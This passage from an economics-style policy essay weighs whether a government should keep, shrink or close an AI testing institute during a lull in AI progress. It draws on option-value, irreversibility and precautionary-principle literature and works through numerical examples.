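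A government that will learn when it needs the institute, and can rebuild it cheaply, has less reason to keep it running just in case. With a rebuilding cost of 3, the prospect of this news weakens the case for keeping the institute when the chance of renewed progress is between 25 and 33 per cent. If rebuilding costs 4 or more, the prospect of news either strengthens that case or makes no difference.

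Nobody has rebuilt a closed AI testing institute, so the official doesn't know which case applies. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, considers a developer who doesn't know whether a change to the environment will be reversible. The more likely the change is to be irreversible, the less the developer should change. The same reasoning applies to the institute. At the usual 0.2 chance of renewed progress, keeping it is worth 0.4, while closing it is worth 0.8 if rebuilding costs 3 and nothing if rebuilding is impossible. The official should therefore keep the institute if there is more than an even chance that a later government could not rebuild it.

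### Choosing how much to keep

A real government also chooses how large an institute to keep. In Epstein's example of a choice of degree, a planner can pave any share of some farmland for highways, and can pave more later but never remove a road. If the benefits in each period depend only on how much farmland is left in that period, better future information leads the planner to pave less now. The information has this effect only if some of the possible messages would lead the planner to pave more later and others would make the planner wish there were more farmland left.

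Suppose, similarly, that the first half of an institute's staff bring three-quarters of its benefit, so that keeping a share k of the institute brings 8 × (2k − k²) if progress resumes. Keeping a share k costs k times the full running cost, and the chance that progress resumes is 0.2. The table shows the best share to keep in the first period.

| Cost of restoring the whole institute | Share to keep if no news will come | Share to keep if conclusive news will come |
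|---|---|---|
| Restoration impossible | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 0% |

The prospect of news favours a larger institute, as with the farmland, if restoration costs more than 5, and favours closing if it costs less. This threshold is also the break-even rebuilding cost for the all-or-nothing choice. The calculation leaves out the main attraction of a reduced core, which is that it makes the rest cheaper to restore.

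Mäler shows that no general rule holds once a developer can undo a change at a fixed cost per unit. His formulas also imply that better information reduces small first steps and increases large ones, though he claims the reverse because he treats a concave part of a curve as convex. Graham-Tomasi likewise warned in 1993 that, without further assumptions, the tax that would make an uninformed decision-maker choose correctly can be negative, which here would mean a subsidy for cutting the institute now.

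Whether the prospect of learning more justifies caution now can also depend on people's attitudes to risk. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models a society that consumes a product that may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on total consumption over time, and scientists will later learn more about how severe it is. Better science has two opposite effects on how much people should consume now. They will be able to choose more wisely later, so they can expect to be better off, which gives them a reason to consume more now. But they will also consume a lot after good news and little after bad news, which makes the future more variable and gives them a reason to consume less now.

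Which effect is stronger depends on the curvature of the utility function v, which measures how much satisfaction people get from each level of consumption. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much they dislike gambles, and absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues show that better information favours early caution only if P is at least 2A. For people whose attitude to proportional gambles is the same at every level of wealth, this condition holds only if they would accept an even chance of doubling or halving their wealth. Most people would probably refuse that gamble, but published estimates of risk aversion vary so widely that Gollier and colleagues do not settle whether the condition holds.

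In their simulations, when preferences meet the condition, moving from no information to fairly good information cuts early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if nobody can reduce the accumulated stock faster than it decays naturally. With more risk-averse preferences, better information increases early consumption if the stock can be reduced freely. If it cannot, early consumption first falls and then rises as the information improves.

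For an institute funded at the level of Britain's, these attitudes to risk make little difference to how the costs are weighed. Spending £66m more or less does not noticeably change the wealth of a country whose government spends more than £1tn a year, so an official can value each pound equally and use the simpler results. Attitudes to risk matter if the harm that oversight might prevent is large enough to reduce national income. In that case, an official cannot show from theory alone that the prospect of better information about AI calls for more oversight now.

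Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think economists have made too much of such exceptions. They argue that a problem can fail Gollier and colleagues' condition and still favour the flexible choice. The two groups disagree partly because Gollier and colleagues wanted a condition that guarantees the result for every improvement in information, while Narain and colleagues ask whether the result holds in a particular problem.

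Narain and colleagues accept two exceptions, both of which they consider unusual. The first comes from Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont, who in 1984 described a payoff that rises and falls in waves. A decision-maker who knows the true state stops at the first peak and has no use for extra room in that state, while one who does not know it still gains from more room. An institute would resemble this case only if it became less useful as it grew and then more useful again. The second exception is Epstein's saver, who consumes more now because better information will make later choices easier. Narain and colleagues' simulations suggest that the cause is a strong wish for steady consumption over time, not risk aversion.

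Their later work, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, gives a simpler test. The result holds if information becomes more valuable as the decision-maker becomes more flexible. For oversight, the official can ask whether news of renewed progress would be worth more to a government with an institute than to one without. It would be if rebuilding the institute took a year, but might not be if the government could hire a private team within weeks.

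### How large the effect is

Economists have rarely measured what the prospect of learning is worth, and the best-known estimates conflict. Bulte, van Soest and colleagues (2002), in *Forest Conservation in Costa Rica*, calculated how much primary forest the country should keep when the benefits to people who value the forest without using it are uncertain but rising. Uncertainty gave a substantial extra reason to conserve, but the upward trend in benefits and payments from other countries mattered more. The study found that further clearing might be justified without those payments. The OECD concludes that quasi-option value mattered much less here than ordinary questions of valuation, and notes that a 1996 study had a similar result.

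Corrigan, Kling and Zhao (2008), in *Willingness to Pay and the Cost of Commitment*, found a much larger effect at Clear Lake in Iowa. They asked local people how much they would pay for cleaner water. Someone who agrees to pay now gives up the chance to learn more over the next year about what the improvement is worth to them. The "commitment cost" is the compensation they would need for giving up that chance. According to the OECD, it came to more than 75 per cent of the average amount people would pay. In an earlier version, *The Dynamic Formation of Willingness to Pay* (2003), people who could postpone their decision offered significantly less than those who faced a now-or-never choice. But the survey had only 158 respondents, and the payments were hypothetical. Some people may also have welcomed a delay simply because they did not want to pay.

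AI oversight is like the lake in that useful news may arrive within a year and little is lost by waiting for it. In most other ways it is closer to the forest. The prospect of news changes the first decision only within a narrow range of probabilities, and disagreement about the benefit matters more. In both cases, foreigners also receive many of the benefits. AISI tests models that people use all over the world, but British taxpayers pay for it. A British government that counted only domestic benefits would close the institute earlier than one that counted them all. An agreement to share the cost might therefore affect the decision more than a better estimate of quasi-option value.

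The OECD also quotes the environmental economist Myrick Freeman and his co-authors, who point out that anyone already comparing complete plans has no reason to calculate quasi-option value. An official who has compared "keep it, learn, then choose" with "close it now" has already counted the benefit of learning.

### Unknown probabilities and extreme outcomes

The official may have no defensible figure for the chance that fast progress will resume. The OECD notes that waiting can still help if it reveals the probabilities. An AI plateau would probably reveal only some of them. Each year of the plateau would show something about how long slowdowns last, but even a long plateau would not show how dangerous a system that nobody had built would be.

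Some decision rules don't need a precise probability. If progress resumes after a closure, the country loses the benefit of 8, while keeping the institute for both periods costs 2. An official who wants to avoid the worst outcome will keep the institute. An official who thinks the chance of progress resuming is between 2 and 30 per cent, and plans for the top of that range, will also keep it, because 30 per cent is above the break-even chance of 14 per cent. Economists call a dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

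In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich list ambiguity aversion, irreversibility and the precautionary response to a more variable future as three possible economic grounds for the precautionary principle. A well-known version of the principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, illustrates the principle with the ozone layer. By 1974 scientists had warned that chlorine could destroy ozone at high altitude, but governments did not agree to cut emissions until the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Treich concedes that in 1974 a catastrophe looked unlikely and the cost of cuts would probably have exceeded the expected benefits, but he objects that this calculation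 ignores how hard the damage would be to reverse and how quickly knowledge was improving.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a narrower principle for irreversible or catastrophic harms. He thinks society should sometimes pay extra to keep its options open until it knows more, and should give special weight to the worst outcomes when nobody can assign probabilities. But he rejects a general rule against taking risks, because regulation and inaction both carry risks and the rule would therefore forbid everything.

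Precautionary arguments, like Winter and Bullock's case for almost unlimited spending, are open to the objection that they can justify any expense. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost Britain £3tn, roughly a year's national income. Spending £66m on the institute would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe that year by one in 45,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so nobody can show that the institute fails to achieve it. The same calculation would support an equally large office for any other danger that could cost £3tn. This is a strong objection to relying only on the size of the catastrophe. The official also needs evidence that spending the money elsewhere, for example on preparing for pandemics, would not reduce catastrophic risk more.

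Gollier and Treich warn that interest groups may also exploit a lack of evidence, and that governments can use precaution for demagogy or protectionism. For example, a large AI company might support expensive tests because smaller competitors could not afford them.

Treich proposes making precautions temporary. He defines a precautionary measure as a prudent decision made while science is incomplete and revised as it improves. The institute would meet this definition if it had a yearly budget and written conditions for closing, but not if it were a permanent office justified by a worst-case scenario. Treich adds that ignoring irreversibility and scientific progress may lead policymakers to spend heavily on phantom risks and too little on catastrophic ones.

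For some dangers, the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Waiting would have no quasi-option value in that case, because the evidence would come too late to use. Oversight could still be worth funding as protection, but the official would have to show that it could reduce the danger even without advance warning.

### An option that nobody uses

An option has value only if its holder can and will use it. Tewari cites a warning by the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal (2004) that many decisions made in stages are not real options. To have a real option, the holder needs a credible right to act later, a limited loss if things go badly, and a meaningful decision to make then.

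Britain's institute has only part of the first, because companies give it access voluntarily and other agencies hold the power to act on its findings. If the companies withdrew that access during a plateau, the government would be paying for an option it could not use.

The later decision is a more serious problem, because the government must be willing both to act if progress resumes and to close the institute if it does not. The earlier calculations allowed for each failure separately. With a chance s that ministers act on a warning and a chance g that an unnecessary institute survives for one more period, keeping it is worth

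−1 + 1.4s − 0.8g

With s at 0.9 and g at 0.1, this is 0.18, less than half the original gain of 0.4. With s at 0.8 and g at 0.2, it is slightly negative, so fairly ordinary failures can remove the whole advantage of waiting. In the US, where the White House sidelined its testing centre before changing course, an official in 2025 could reasonably have assumed that s was much lower than 0.8.

One reply is that the relevant s is the chance that ministers will listen after progress resumes, which may be higher than the chance that they listen now. A frightening new model gets more attention than a routine report, as the American reaction to Claude Mythos showed. A testing team that ministers ignore for two years could be valuable in the third. But the same reply could be made for any neglected office, so it needs some evidence, such as a minister's commitment to respond publicly to serious findings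 or a law that makes certain results trigger a review.

People other than ministers can also use the findings. A legislature needs to know what models can do before it writes a law about them. A court deciding whether a company was negligent needs to know which dangers testers had found and when the company heard about them. Customers, journalists and local officials can put pressure on a company without any new legal power. In the example, keeping the institute is not worthwhile if ministers act on only half the warnings. But if a legislature or court would independently act on half of the rest, somebody acts on three-quarters of all warnings, just above the break-even level of 71 per cent.

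That figure is generous, since legislatures are slow and courts usually act after the harm. These audiences may also ignore the warnings that ministers ignore, particularly when the evidence is technical. Their attention has some value, but probably not enough to justify keeping an institute that every minister ignores.

Their oversight may matter more for the decision to close. Gollier and colleagues suggest that the precautionary principle could protect society against opportunistic decision-makers it cannot easily monitor. A minister who closes a testing institute gets the savings immediately, while a successor may bear the harm. If the law required the minister to publish the evidence for a plateau before closing the institute, legislators and outside experts could challenge weak evidence in time. They could do this only if the institute had been publishing its results, rather than sharing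 them only with companies and ministers.
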